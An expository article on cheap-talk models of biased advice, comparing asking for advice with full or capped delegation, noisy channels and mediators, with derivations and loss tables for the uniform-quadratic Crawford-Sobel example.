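# Drawing more information from a biased adviser: mediators, noise, conversation and several advisers compared with delegation

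## Why a biased adviser's report is vague, and what delegation gains

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send, cannot be verified and commit nobody to anything. A good deal of professional advice fits this description, as when a division manager tells head office how large a new plant should be, or a committee tells a legislature what a bill would do. The adviser, which may be a person, an organisation or an AI system, knows a fact that bears on the decision. The decision maker has the authority to act but does not know the fact. If both want the same outcome, the adviser can simply report it. The difficulty arises when the adviser is biased and would prefer a somewhat different action from the one the decision maker would choose with the same knowledge.

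A decision maker with a biased adviser can ask for advice and then decide, or can delegate the decision to the adviser. Asking for advice loses information because the decision maker cannot take the adviser at their word, while delegating loses control because the adviser will act on the bias. In the standard economic model, delegation usually gives the better result as long as the bias is moderate, because the adviser's advice is surprisingly vague.

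### The model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the model on which most later work on biased advice builds. In its simplest version, the unknown fact, called the state, is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser observes θ and sends a message to the decision maker, who reads it and chooses an action y, also a number. The decision maker wants y to equal θ and suffers a loss of (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser wants y to equal θ + b and suffers a loss of (y − θ − b)². The bias b is positive, the same in every state, and known to both parties.

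Suppose head office's ideal spending on the plant is between 0 and 100 million, and the manager always wants to spend 10 million more. Then b is 0.1.

The decision maker's average loss measures how well each arrangement works. It is zero with perfect information. With no information, the decision maker does best by choosing 0.5, the average state, and the average loss is then the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.0833. An arrangement with a higher average loss than this is worse than never consulting the adviser.

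### Why exact reports fail

Suppose head office believed every report. If the right size is 40 million, the manager wants 50 million and reports that. Head office could respond by subtracting 10 million from every report, but the manager would then add 20 million to the right size and report 60 million. Whatever discount head office applies, the manager gains by adding 10 million more than the discount, so no code that reveals the exact right size is stable.

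A pattern of advice and response can survive only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that the adviser has no better message to send than the prescribed one, and the decision maker takes the best action given what each message implies about the state. A short argument, given in a more general form in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024), shows how coarse such a pattern must be. For any two actions that different messages lead to, one low and one high, there is some state t in which the adviser is indifferent between them. Because the adviser wants t + b in that state, the two actions must lie at equal distances on either side of t + b. The adviser prefers the low action in states below t and the high one in states above t. A decision maker who receives the message for the low action can therefore infer that the state is at most t, so the low action is also at most t.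 This puts the low action at least b below the midpoint, t + b, and the high action is equally far above it. Any two actions that advice can bring about are thus at least 2b apart.

Only a limited number of actions fit between 0 and 1 at that spacing. The adviser's message in effect names an interval containing the state, and the decision maker chooses its midpoint. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, for a wider class of preferences than squared loss. The result stands, although Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original existence proof and supplied a correct one.

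The result depends on the state being continuous. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. An adviser with a bias of 3/16 will not report them exactly, since an adviser in state 0 does better by claiming 1/4. But with a bias below 1/8, even the smallest exaggeration would move the decision further from what the adviser wants than the truth would, so exact reports are credible. As the grid of states gets finer, smaller exaggerations become possible and exact reports stop being credible.

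### How many intervals, and how much they cost

The positions of the boundaries follow from the indifference condition. Call three successive boundaries a₀, a₁ and a₂. At a₁ the adviser wants a₁ + b, and must be exactly halfway between the midpoint of the interval below and the midpoint of the interval above:

a₁ + b = ½ [ (a₀ + a₁)/2 + (a₁ + a₂)/2 ].

Rearranging gives a₂ − a₁ = (a₁ − a₀) + 4b, so each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) explain that the intervals widen because a manager who always wants larger projects is less believable the larger the project he recommends. Reports of low states can be fairly precise because they run against the adviser's interest, but reports of high states cannot.

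If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, the widths sum to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this inequality is the largest number of intervals that advice can support.

The loss takes one more step. Once the decision maker knows that the state lies in an interval of width w, the remaining variance is w²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability w. Each interval therefore contributes w³/12. Adding up these contributions over widths that rise in steps of 4b gives

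expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals. The second is the penalty for their being unequal.

With b = 0.1 the largest possible N is 2, since three intervals would require 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 to be below 1. The boundary is at 0.3, so the manager can say only whether the right size is below or above 30 million. Head office builds for 15 million if it is below and 65 million if it is above. At the boundary the manager would like 40 million, which is equally far from 15 million and 65 million. The expected loss is 1/48 + 0.01 = 0.0308. With b = 0.2 there are still two intervals, but the boundary falls to 0.1, so nine times out of ten the manager sends the same message and head office chooses 0.55. The expected loss rises to 0.0608. When b is 0.25 or more, N is 1 and the manager's advice conveys no information.

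The vagueness hurts the adviser too. The decision maker responds to each message with the average state it implies, so the adviser's expected loss is always the decision maker's expected loss plus b², as Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) point out in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, which uses the same model. At b = 0.1, the adviser loses 0.0408 on average, but would lose only 0.0100 if they could commit in advance to telling the exact truth. Both parties would be better off under that commitment, but the adviser cannot make it, because in each state a small exaggeration would benefit them.

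### The equilibrium with no information, and the choice among equilibria

The inequality above fixes the largest possible number of intervals, and every smaller number, down to one, is also possible. In the equilibrium with a single interval, which the literature calls babbling, the adviser's messages are unrelated to the state and the decision maker ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, because the messages contain no information and the decision maker would ignore them whatever the adviser said. Such an equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk model, however small the bias.

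Comparisons between advice and delegation nearly always use the equilibrium with the most intervals. This is reasonable because both parties prefer it, since their losses differ only by the constant b². Wolitzky also describes a supporting argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel from 2008. Because the adviser is biased upwards, a claim that the state is 0, the lowest possible, ought to be believable. In a sensible equilibrium, an adviser who observes 0 should therefore not gain by making that claim. At b = 0.1, this adviser wants an action of 0.1. If the decision maker ignores all messages and chooses 0.5, the action misses by 0.4, whereas revealing the state would bring an action of 0, which misses by only 0.1, so the uninformative equilibrium fails this test. In the equilibrium with two intervals, the adviser already gets 0.15, which misses by 0.05, and would not gain by revealing the state.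 This argument gives a reason to expect the better equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that two parties will find it. The figures for one-shot advice here are therefore its best case, and delegation is compared with that.

### Handing over the decision

Under full delegation the adviser makes the decision without restriction and chooses θ + b in every state. The action therefore misses the decision maker's ideal by b, and the loss is b². At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.0100, about a third of the loss under advice. At b = 0.2 it is 0.0400, compared with 0.0608 under advice.

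Under one-shot advice, head office is right on average, but with b = 0.1 it can be out by as much as 35 million in either direction, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 18 million. Under delegation, it overspends by 10 million every time.

A decision maker can improve on this by limiting the adviser's choices. The theory of such limits goes back to Holmström (1977, 1984). According to Alonso and Matouschek, he posed the general problem, in which the decision maker commits to a set of permitted actions and the adviser picks one, and proved that a best set exists without working out what it looks like. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the problem for a uniformly distributed state.

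Since the adviser always wants to go too high, the natural restriction is a ceiling. Let the ceiling be c. In states below c − b it does not bind: the adviser chooses θ + b and the loss is b². In higher states the adviser wants more than c and settles for c itself, so the loss is (c − θ)². Averaging over all states gives

expected loss = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising c changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best ceiling is therefore 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.1, the manager may spend up to 90 million and the loss is 0.0087. For b = 0.2, the ceiling is 80 million and the loss is 0.0293.

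The ceiling should be at 1 − b because it binds in states from 1 − 2b to 1, and the average of those states is 1 − b. When the ceiling binds, the action is therefore exactly what the decision maker would have chosen on learning only that the state was in that range. The adviser has discretion in the states where detailed knowledge is worth accepting a bias of b, and the ceiling applies where the average does better.

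Goltsman and colleagues proved that no binding rule beats the plain ceiling, even one that responds to some reports with a lottery over actions to make exaggeration risky. Random actions can reduce the adviser's incentive to exaggerate, but the variance they add always hurts the decision maker more than the extra honesty helps. Goltsman and colleagues also showed that once b exceeds 1/2, the best binding rule is to choose 0.5 whatever the adviser reports. Outside the uniform example, the best set of permitted actions can be more complicated. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised it in general and found that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

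Melumad and Shibano found that when disagreement is large enough, setting up a channel for the adviser's information can help the decision maker but leave the adviser worse off than if the adviser had said nothing. This does not happen with a constant bias and a uniform state. In that case, the adviser's expected loss under the best ceiling is 8b³/3, which for every b below 1/2 is less than the 1/12 + b² the adviser would lose if the decision maker acted alone.

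### Dessein's comparison

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision maker does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. The two formulas confirm this in the uniform example. Whenever N is 2 or more, the second term of the advice loss, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b², the loss from full delegation, and the first term adds to it. Full delegation therefore beats advice at every bias for which advice conveys anything. When advice conveys nothing, its loss is 1/12, so delegation still wins until b reaches the square root of 1/12, about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of the state. In this example, the decision maker should therefore keep the decision only if the bias exceeds that standard deviation.

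| Bias b | Intervals N | One-shot advice | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

Delegation's advantage over advice is proportionally greatest when the bias, b, is small. The loss from delegation shrinks with the square of the bias, while the loss from advice shrinks only in proportion to the bias and is roughly b/3 for small b. Even a slight temptation to exaggerate makes the adviser's report much less precise. At b = 0.01, the adviser can distinguish seven intervals, the widest of which still covers more than a quarter of the whole range. The loss is then 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation.

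The bottom two rows of the table show where full delegation stops being worthwhile. At b = 0.3, giving the adviser unrestricted choice is worse than deciding without any information, but letting the adviser choose up to a ceiling of 0.7 is still clearly better. Some delegation remains worthwhile up to b = 0.5, well beyond the limit for full delegation.

The result assumes squared loss. Dessein (2000), in an earlier version of the same paper, lists the decision maker's risk aversion among the factors that determine the gain from delegation. In the uniform example, greater aversion to large errors strengthens the case for delegation wherever it already does better, because delegation replaces errors of varying size with a constant one. The intervals do not change as long as both parties care only about the distance from their ideal action.

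Dessein also considered delegating to an intermediary whose bias lies between zero and the adviser's, and who decides after hearing the adviser. The two formulas also cover this case. With b = 0.2, an intermediary with a bias of 0.15 differs from the adviser by only 0.05 and can get advice in three intervals. The decision maker then loses 0.0159 from the remaining vagueness and 0.0225 from the intermediary's bias, or 0.0384 in all. This is slightly better than the 0.0400 under full delegation but clearly worse than the 0.0293 with a ceiling. At b = 0.1, no intermediary improves on delegating to the adviser.

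A decision maker can also keep the decision and pay the adviser for information. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, worked out the best contract in which payment depends on the adviser's message and the decision maker stays free to choose the action. After counting the payments, this contract is better for the decision maker than full delegation only when b is above 0.244.

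### The promise not to interfere

Delegation works in these comparisons because the decision maker cannot take the decision back. An adviser with full authority chooses θ + b, so anyone who sees the choice and knows b can subtract b to find the state. The decision maker would then like to overrule the adviser and choose θ. If that were possible, an adviser who expected it would not reveal the state, and the result would be the same as with one-shot advice. According to Wolitzky, the whole difference between the two models is that the decision maker can commit to a rule for responding under delegation but not under cheap talk. Dessein similarly concluded that keeping a right of veto over the adviser's choice typically leaves the decision maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

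Real organisations can seldom commit so firmly. Krishna and Morgan note that senior managers can and sometimes do intervene case by case, and Alonso and Matouschek borrow the phrase that delegated decision rights are "loaned, not owned". Alonso and Matouschek studied a decision maker who is held back only by reputation. A long-lived decision maker faces a new adviser in each period, everybody learns the state afterwards, and after one broken promise all later advisers fall back on one-shot advice. By overruling an adviser who has full authority, the decision maker gains b² once but loses the difference between the advice loss and b² in every later period. The promise therefore holds if the discount factor, which is the value the decision maker places on each period relative to the one before, is at least b² divided by the advice loss. This minimum is 0.32 for b = 0.1 and 0.66 for b = 0.2,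 so the decision maker needs only modest patience when the bias is modest. Alonso and Matouschek found that full delegation is never the best arrangement, even for a very patient decision maker. For small biases and almost all common distributions of the state, the best arrangement has a threshold below which the decision maker approves whatever the adviser proposes.

### What the comparison leaves out

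Dessein compares delegation with one way of taking advice. The comparison assumes that the adviser speaks once, directly to the decision maker, who hears the message exactly as sent and consults nobody else. A decision maker may be able to change these conditions. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, their entry for an economics dictionary, list longer conversations, additional experts and contracts as ways to get more information from a biased adviser.

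When a single adviser knows the state and receives no payment, no way of arranging the talk can bring the loss below that of capped delegation. Goltsman and colleagues observe that a binding rule can reproduce any outcome of non-binding talk, whether the parties talk face to face or through somebody else. The best binding rule is capped delegation with the ceiling at 1 − b. At b = 0.1, a better way of taking this adviser's advice could reduce the loss from 0.0308 to no lower than 0.0087, and would have to reduce it to 0.0100 to match full delegation.

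## A noisy channel between adviser and decision maker

In one-shot advice, the decision maker reads exactly the message the adviser sent. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) dropped this assumption in *Noisy talk* and found that a channel that occasionally garbles messages can leave both parties better off. In the uniform example, a small enough amount of noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2.

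They trace the idea to a 1991 textbook by the game theorist Roger Myerson. In his example, which has two states and three actions, reliable messages convey nothing, but communication becomes possible if the adviser has to use a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The adviser sends the pigeon in just one of the two states. If it arrives, the decision maker knows the state. If it doesn't, the decision maker can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, and has to allow for both. Both parties prefer this outcome to the one with reliable messages.

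In the model of Blume and colleagues, the adviser observes the state and sends a number between 0 and 1 as a message. With a small probability ε, the channel replaces this number with another drawn at random from the same range. The decision maker cannot tell whether the message was replaced. The preferences and the distribution of the state are the same as before.

### Why noise can help

Noise does harm because a garbled message carries no information about the state. It also has a less obvious benefit, which comes from how the decision maker responds to messages that might be garbled.

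The adviser chooses a message as if it will get through, because the choice makes no difference if the channel discards it. Noise therefore affects the adviser's choice only through the decision maker's response. A decision maker who receives a message indicating a low state has to allow for the chance that it is an error, in which case the state could be anywhere, and so takes a higher action than the message alone would justify. This makes an adviser who always wants higher actions willing to send the low message in states where they would otherwise have exaggerated.

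When a message indicates a high state, the same caution leads the decision maker to choose a lower action, further from what the adviser wants. Blume and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing which messages the adviser uses so that an error almost never looks like a high message.

### A full example with a bias of 0.2

Suppose the manager in the earlier example wants to spend 20 million more than head office would, so b = 0.2. With a reliable channel, the boundary between the manager's two messages is at 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.0608.

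Now suppose the channel replaces one message in 16 with a random draw from a continuous range of numbers. The manager and head office reserve one number to mean "large". The manager sends this number if the state is above 0.2, and otherwise picks at random among the other numbers. An error has zero chance of producing the reserved number, so head office knows that "large" is genuine and responds with 0.6, the midpoint of the states from 0.2 to 1.

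Any other number can reach head office in two ways. The state may be below 0.2, which has probability 0.2, or the state may be above 0.2 and the channel may have garbled the message, which has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. Four-fifths of these messages thus come from states that average 0.1, and one-fifth from states that average 0.6. The best response is the overall average:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2.

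Head office therefore chooses 0.2 after every message except "large". In state 0.2 the manager wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.2 and 0.6. They prefer 0.2 in lower states and 0.6 in higher ones, so the manager will follow the code, which makes it an equilibrium. Without noise it would not be an equilibrium, because head office would respond to the low message with 0.1. A manager in state 0.2 would then prefer 0.6, which misses their ideal by 0.2, to 0.1, which misses it by 0.3.

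If the message gets through, the loss is 0.2³/3 from the states below 0.2, where the action is at the top edge of the interval, and 0.8³/12 from the states above, where it is at the midpoint. These add up to 0.0453. If the channel garbles the message, head office chooses 0.2 whatever the state, and the average loss is (0.2³ + 0.8³)/3 = 0.1733. Weighting the two cases gives

expected loss = (15/16) × 0.0453 + (1/16) × 0.1733 = 0.0533.

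This is about 12 per cent less than the 0.0608 under a reliable channel. The manager's expected loss falls by the same amount, because it still equals head office's loss plus b².

Blume and colleagues' method splits the change in loss into three parts. Moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.2 divides the states more evenly, which by itself would cut the loss by 0.0175. Garbling one message in 16 would add back 0.0025 even if head office could recognise the errors. Head office cannot recognise them, so it has to respond to genuine low messages with an action that is too high, which adds another 0.0075.

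### A smaller bias

In an example from Blume and colleagues with b = 0.1, the best amount of noise is only 1/126. A reliable channel supports two intervals at this bias, with a boundary at 0.3. The noisy channel supports three, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32, and the decision maker responds with the actions 0.10, 0.18 and 0.66. An adviser in state 0.04 wants 0.14, halfway between the first two actions, and one in state 0.32 wants 0.42, halfway between the second and third.

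An error rate below 1 per cent can have this effect because the lowest interval is so narrow that the adviser seldom has reason to send the lowest message. When the decision maker receives that message, it is therefore an error 16 per cent of the time. This raises the decision maker's response from 0.02, the midpoint of the interval, to 0.10.

The expected loss falls only slightly, however, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer division of the states lowers it by 0.0028, but the lost messages raise it by 0.0004 and the distorted response to the lowest message raises it by 0.0015.

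### Which messages each interval uses

The choice of which words or numbers stand for which interval matters only if the channel is noisy, because an interval's share of the available messages then determines how often an error will look like a message from that interval. Blume and colleagues proved that two codes that give the intervals different shares always produce different outcomes. They call the code in the examples above front-loading because it assigns almost all the messages to the lowest interval.

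How the code divides messages between the intervals can decide whether noise helps at all. With b = 0.2 and the error rate still at 1/16, reversing the code gives the low interval the single reserved number and the high interval all the rest. Errors now look like high messages and pull the high action down. The indifference condition then puts the boundary at 0.097, slightly worse than with no noise, and the loss rises to 0.0630. If each interval uses half the messages, the boundary is at 0.166 and the loss is 0.0556, still above the 0.0533 achieved by front-loading.

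Blume and colleagues point out that a simpler arrangement has the same effect as this code. In it, messages sometimes get lost instead of garbled, and the adviser sends nothing if the state is in the lowest interval. A decision maker who hears nothing must weigh the chance that the adviser had nothing to report against the chance that a report went missing. Suppose b = 0.2, a manager writes to head office only about plants above 20 million, and the post room loses one letter in 16. This produces exactly the same losses as those worked out above.

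Noise also makes many more equilibria possible. For a given error rate there is generally a continuum of them, one for each way of dividing up the messages, and the uninformative equilibrium remains. Some have infinitely many intervals, though Blume and colleagues' construction of these requires an error rate of at least 9.5 per cent when b = 0.1. If the error rate exceeds 2b, there are equilibria in which the adviser reports the lowest states exactly. But more intervals do not necessarily mean a lower loss, because the noise needed to support them also destroys information.

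### The best amount of noise at each bias

For the front-loading code, Blume and colleagues derived the best error rate for every bias below 1/2. Let N be the smallest whole number for which 2bN² is at least 1. The code then uses N intervals, and the best error rate is

ε = [1 − 2b(N − 1)²] [2bN² − 1] / { 4N(N − 1) [1 − b − b²N(N − 1)] }.

The resulting loss is b(1 − b)/3. No other code or error rate can reduce it further, because a noisy channel is a simple kind of mediator, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can achieve a smaller loss.

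The second bracket in the numerator is zero when b = 1/(2N²), at biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At these biases it is best to add no noise. With b = 1/8, for example, the best boundary for the front-loading code is at 0.25, and one-shot advice already puts it there. Noise is most useful about midway between these points, where one-shot advice has just lost an interval or is about to lose one. At b = 1/4, where one-shot advice stops conveying anything, the best noise reduces the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0625.

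| Bias b | Best error rate | One-shot advice | Advice with best noise | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 13.5% | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 19.6% | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |

For small biases, noise closes almost none of the gap between advice and delegation. Noisy advice beats full delegation once b exceeds 0.25, the point at which b(1 − b)/3 equals b², whereas ordinary advice does so only above 0.289. Capped delegation remains better than noisy advice throughout.

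For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, Blume and colleagues found that any error rate below 100 per cent improves on one-shot advice. This is because an adviser with so large a bias will not admit to a low state if the decision maker takes the admission at face value, but may do so if the decision maker allows for error. The result partly extends beyond the uniform example. Under a standard regularity condition, noise makes some communication possible at biases slightly too large for one-shot advice, which benefits the decision maker but may not benefit the adviser. Blume and colleagues also report that noise can still help both parties when the loss is proportional to the distance from the ideal action rather than to the square of that distance.

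### What the design demands

The noise helps only if it stays in place even though both parties would like to remove it. Suppose again that b = 0.2, and that head office finds a way to check whether a message is genuine. If the manager doesn't know this, head office can respond to genuine low messages with 0.1 and to errors with 0.5, which reduces its loss from 0.0533 to 0.0458. But once the manager expects head office to check, the boundary moves back to 0.1. The noise then only destroys information, and the loss is 0.0622, higher than if the channel had been reliable all along.

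The manager has a similar temptation. In state 0.8 the manager wants a plant of 100 million, but a garbled message results in one of 20 million, so any manager in that position would want to repeat the message. If repeated messages are possible, the manager can make sure that "large" gets through, and the outcome returns to that of one-shot advice.

A noisy channel requires the decision maker to promise not to check what the adviser said. This promise must be as firm as the promise not to overrule the adviser under delegation, and it may be harder to keep, because a follow-up question is easy to ask and looks like ordinary diligence.

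The amount of noise also has to suit the bias. At b = 0.2, the front-loading code does better than a reliable channel at any error rate below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. At b = 0.1, the limit is only about 2.5 per cent. If the designer expects a bias of 0.2 and sets the error rate at 1/16, but the adviser's bias turns out to be 0.1, the loss in the front-loading equilibrium with three intervals is 0.0342, compared with 0.0308 for a reliable channel. If the adviser has no bias, they could report the state exactly over a reliable channel, so noise can only increase the loss.

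Blume and colleagues found one way to relax this requirement. If some messages are more reliable than others, the parties can use messages with close to the best error rate for the higher intervals and all the other messages for the lowest interval. As long as the range of error rates includes the best one, they can get as close as they like to the loss of b(1 − b)/3 without anyone adjusting the channel. Both parties still have to know which messages are reliable and settle on the same code.

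### Experiments with randomised response

The nearest experimental evidence comes from a survey technique called randomised response, which interviewers use for embarrassing questions. In one common version, the respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to select either the question "Have you done this?" or its opposite, "Have you never done this?". The interviewer hears only "yes" or "no", so neither answer is a clear admission. If the device selects the first question three times out of four, and one respondent in five has done the thing, truthful respondents will say "yes" 35 per cent of the time. The interviewer can calculate the one-in-five share from that figure.

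Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, modelled randomised response as a game and tested it in the laboratory by comparing answers given with and without randomisation. Their respondents have a different motive from the biased adviser's. They dislike lying but also dislike what a truthful answer would lead others to believe about them. Randomisation made truthful answers significantly more frequent, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that randomisation would never reduce the information in the answers, measured by how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the respondent's type. In the experiment, randomisation significantly reduced this information, because the noise removed more than the added honesty supplied.

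The published version, *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), puts more weight on the number of possible equilibria. Randomisation increased truth-telling even where the truth reflected badly on the respondent. But the game has many equilibria besides the truthful ones, and behaviour in the laboratory best fitted those in which answers are informative but not fully truthful. In their supplementary material, Blume, Lai and Lim warn that an analyst who assumes the noise makes people honest may misread the answers. The same caution applies to the noisy channel, where the reduction in loss depends on both parties following one particular code out of very many.

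Randomised response also differs from a noisy channel in where the noise enters. The respondent sees which question the device has selected and can still answer however they like, whereas the channel garbles the message after the adviser has sent it. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, studied this difference for informants who fear retaliation. In theory, randomised response should do no better than direct questions, because informants can undo the randomisation when they choose their final answer. Answers should be more informative if the survey itself adds noise to them, which Chassang and Zehnder call hard garbling. In their laboratory experiments, hard garbling did improve on direct questions, which supports the basic idea of the noisy channel. But randomised response also worked much better than predicted, so the participants did not exploit their control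 over the noise as fully as the theory assumes.

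## A neutral mediator, and the limit on what any mediator can achieve

A noisy channel garbles messages whatever their content. A mediator, either a person or a computer program, could be more selective, for instance by merging some of the adviser's reports, holding back others, and choosing what to pass on to the decision maker with probabilities that depend on what the adviser said. Goltsman and colleagues worked out how much the best such mediator can achieve.

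In their model, the adviser reports privately to a mediator who does not know the state. The mediator then recommends an action, using a rule that both parties know in advance. The decision maker hears only the recommendation and can ignore it.

A mediator could follow endlessly many rules, but by a standard result called the revelation principle, it is enough to study those under which the adviser tells the truth and the decision maker obeys. For any equilibrium of any way of arranging the talk, a mediator could ask the adviser for the state, play the adviser's part in that equilibrium, and recommend the action the decision maker would have taken. The adviser has nothing to gain by lying to this mediator, because they had nothing to gain by departing from their original strategy. Any limit on what these rules can achieve therefore also applies to every noisy channel and every conversation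 between the two parties.

### Honesty and obedience

The mediator's rule turns each report r into a lottery over recommendations, with an average ȳ(r) and a variance σ²(r). Because losses are squared, an adviser in state θ who reports r expects to lose

(ȳ(r) − θ − b)² + σ²(r).

The honesty constraint requires that reporting the truth make this as small as possible in every state. The mediator can discourage exaggeration by making the response to high reports more variable.

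The obedience constraint requires every recommendation y to equal the average state given that recommendation, y = E[θ | y]. Otherwise the decision maker would choose a different action.

The two constraints together determine the loss almost completely. Obedience implies that the recommendations y average 1/2 and that their covariance with the state equals their variance. The decision maker's expected loss L is therefore 1/12 − var(y), so more informative recommendations are more spread out.

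Honesty limits how spread out they can be. Let A(θ) be the expected loss of a truthful adviser in state θ. As the state rises, A(θ) changes at the rate 2(θ + b − ȳ(θ)). The adviser's report changes too, but this has no first-order effect because the report was already the best one. Adding up these changes from state 0, averaging over all states and using obedience to replace the average actions with var(y) gives

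adviser's expected loss = A(0) + b − 1/6 + 2 var(y).

The adviser's expected loss is also L + b², as it is under one-shot advice. Substituting 1/12 − L for var(y) and solving for L gives

L = b(1 − b)/3 + A(0)/3.

A(0) cannot be negative because it is an average of squared distances, so no mediator can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches this bound if and only if an adviser in the lowest state is certain to get their preferred action, b. At b = 1/2 the bound equals 1/12, which is the loss with no information, and for larger biases no mediator can help.

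The formula also holds for one-shot advice. With b = 0.2, the lowest message leads to an action of 0.05, but an adviser in state 0 wants 0.2, so A(0) = 0.15² = 0.0225. The formula then gives 0.0533 + 0.0075 = 0.0608, the same loss as before. A mediator can reduce the loss by at most one-third of what the adviser loses in the lowest state under one-shot advice.

Alonso and Rantakari (2022), in *The art of brevity*, explain why the lowest state matters so much. If the lowest recommendation is above b, the mediator can add a lower one, which advisers in the lowest states prefer. The higher recommendations then no longer cover those states, so the mediator can raise those recommendations, and an adviser who wants high actions needs less deterring. If the lowest recommendation is below b, advisers in the lowest states are tempted to exaggerate, and the mediator has to add more variance to higher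 reports to stop them. The lowest action under one-shot advice is too high at b = 0.1, where it is 0.15, and too low at b = 0.2, where it is 0.05.

### Why the mediator has to randomise

A mediator who only relays or censors reports is useless. A censoring mediator might, for example, tell the decision maker only whether the reported state is above or below 0.5. Each report still leads to one certain action, so the adviser chooses from a list of actions, just as under one-shot advice. Goltsman and colleagues point out that the adviser could relay or censor the information without a mediator. Censoring may be useful if the decision maker also has private information, because neither party could then do it alone.

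A mediator adds nothing unless it sometimes responds to the same report in different ways. Suppose b = 0.2 and the manager reports the right size of the plant to a mediator. If the reported state is below 0.2, the mediator recommends 20 million. If it is higher, the mediator recommends 60 million fifteen times out of sixteen and 20 million otherwise. This produces the same outcomes as the noisy channel with its best error rate, and the loss of 0.0533 equals the bound. The manager in state 0 wants 20 million and is certain to get it.

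The manager could not do this alone, because in the higher states they would never send head office the message for a small plant. *Mediated Talk*, an overview by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), gives an example in which the adviser has the reverse difficulty. There are two equally likely states, and without communication the adviser receives a payoff of 2 and the decision maker 7. If the decision maker hears a report that is right two times out of three, they choose a moderate action, and the payoffs rise to about 4.3 and 7.3. But an adviser who expects this response will always send the correct message, because it brings the moderate action that is better for them. The decision maker can then rely on the message completely and takes an extreme action, which gives the adviser nothing. A mediator who garbles one report in three solves the problem, because the adviser can then tell the truth without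 making the decision maker certain of the state.

The best rule is not unique. If two rules reach the bound, a mediator who chooses between them at random reaches it too. For biases up to 1/8, two rounds of talk without a mediator can also reach it.

### The remaining gap to delegation

Subtracting the loss under full delegation, b², from the bound gives

b(1 − b)/3 − b² = b(1 − 4b)/3.

This is positive when b is below 1/4, so full delegation then beats every mediator. Subtracting the loss under capped delegation, b² − 4b³/3, gives

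b(1 − b)/3 − b² + 4b³/3 = b(1 − 2b)²/3,

which is positive for every b below 1/2. Capped delegation therefore beats the best mediator at every bias for which advice is of any use. Its advantage is greatest at b = 1/6, where it is 0.0247.

In the table, a positive difference means that delegation has the lower loss. The last column gives the mediator's reduction in loss as a share of the difference between one-shot advice and full delegation. This share does not apply at b = 0.4, where one-shot advice has a lower loss than delegation.

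| Bias b | Loss with best mediator | Difference from full delegation | Difference from capped delegation | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.0200 | 0.0213 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.0533 | 0.0133 | 0.0240 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0208 | 100% |
| 0.27 | 0.0657 | −0.0072 | 0.0190 | over 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.0800 | −0.0800 | 0.0053 | no gap |

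For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, the share in the last column is (1 − 8b)². One-shot advice has two intervals in this range, and its loss exceeds that of full delegation by exactly 1/48. Its lowest action is 1/4 − b, which differs by |1/4 − 2b| from the action an adviser in state 0 wants. The mediator reduces the loss by one-third of the square of that difference. At b = 1/8 the reduction is zero, because one-shot advice already gives an adviser in state 0 the action they want.

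Between b = 1/4 and about 0.289, full delegation does better than one-shot advice but worse than the best mediator, so mediation reverses Dessein's ranking. At b = 0.27, the loss is 0.0833 with one-shot advice, 0.0729 under full delegation and 0.0657 with the best mediator.

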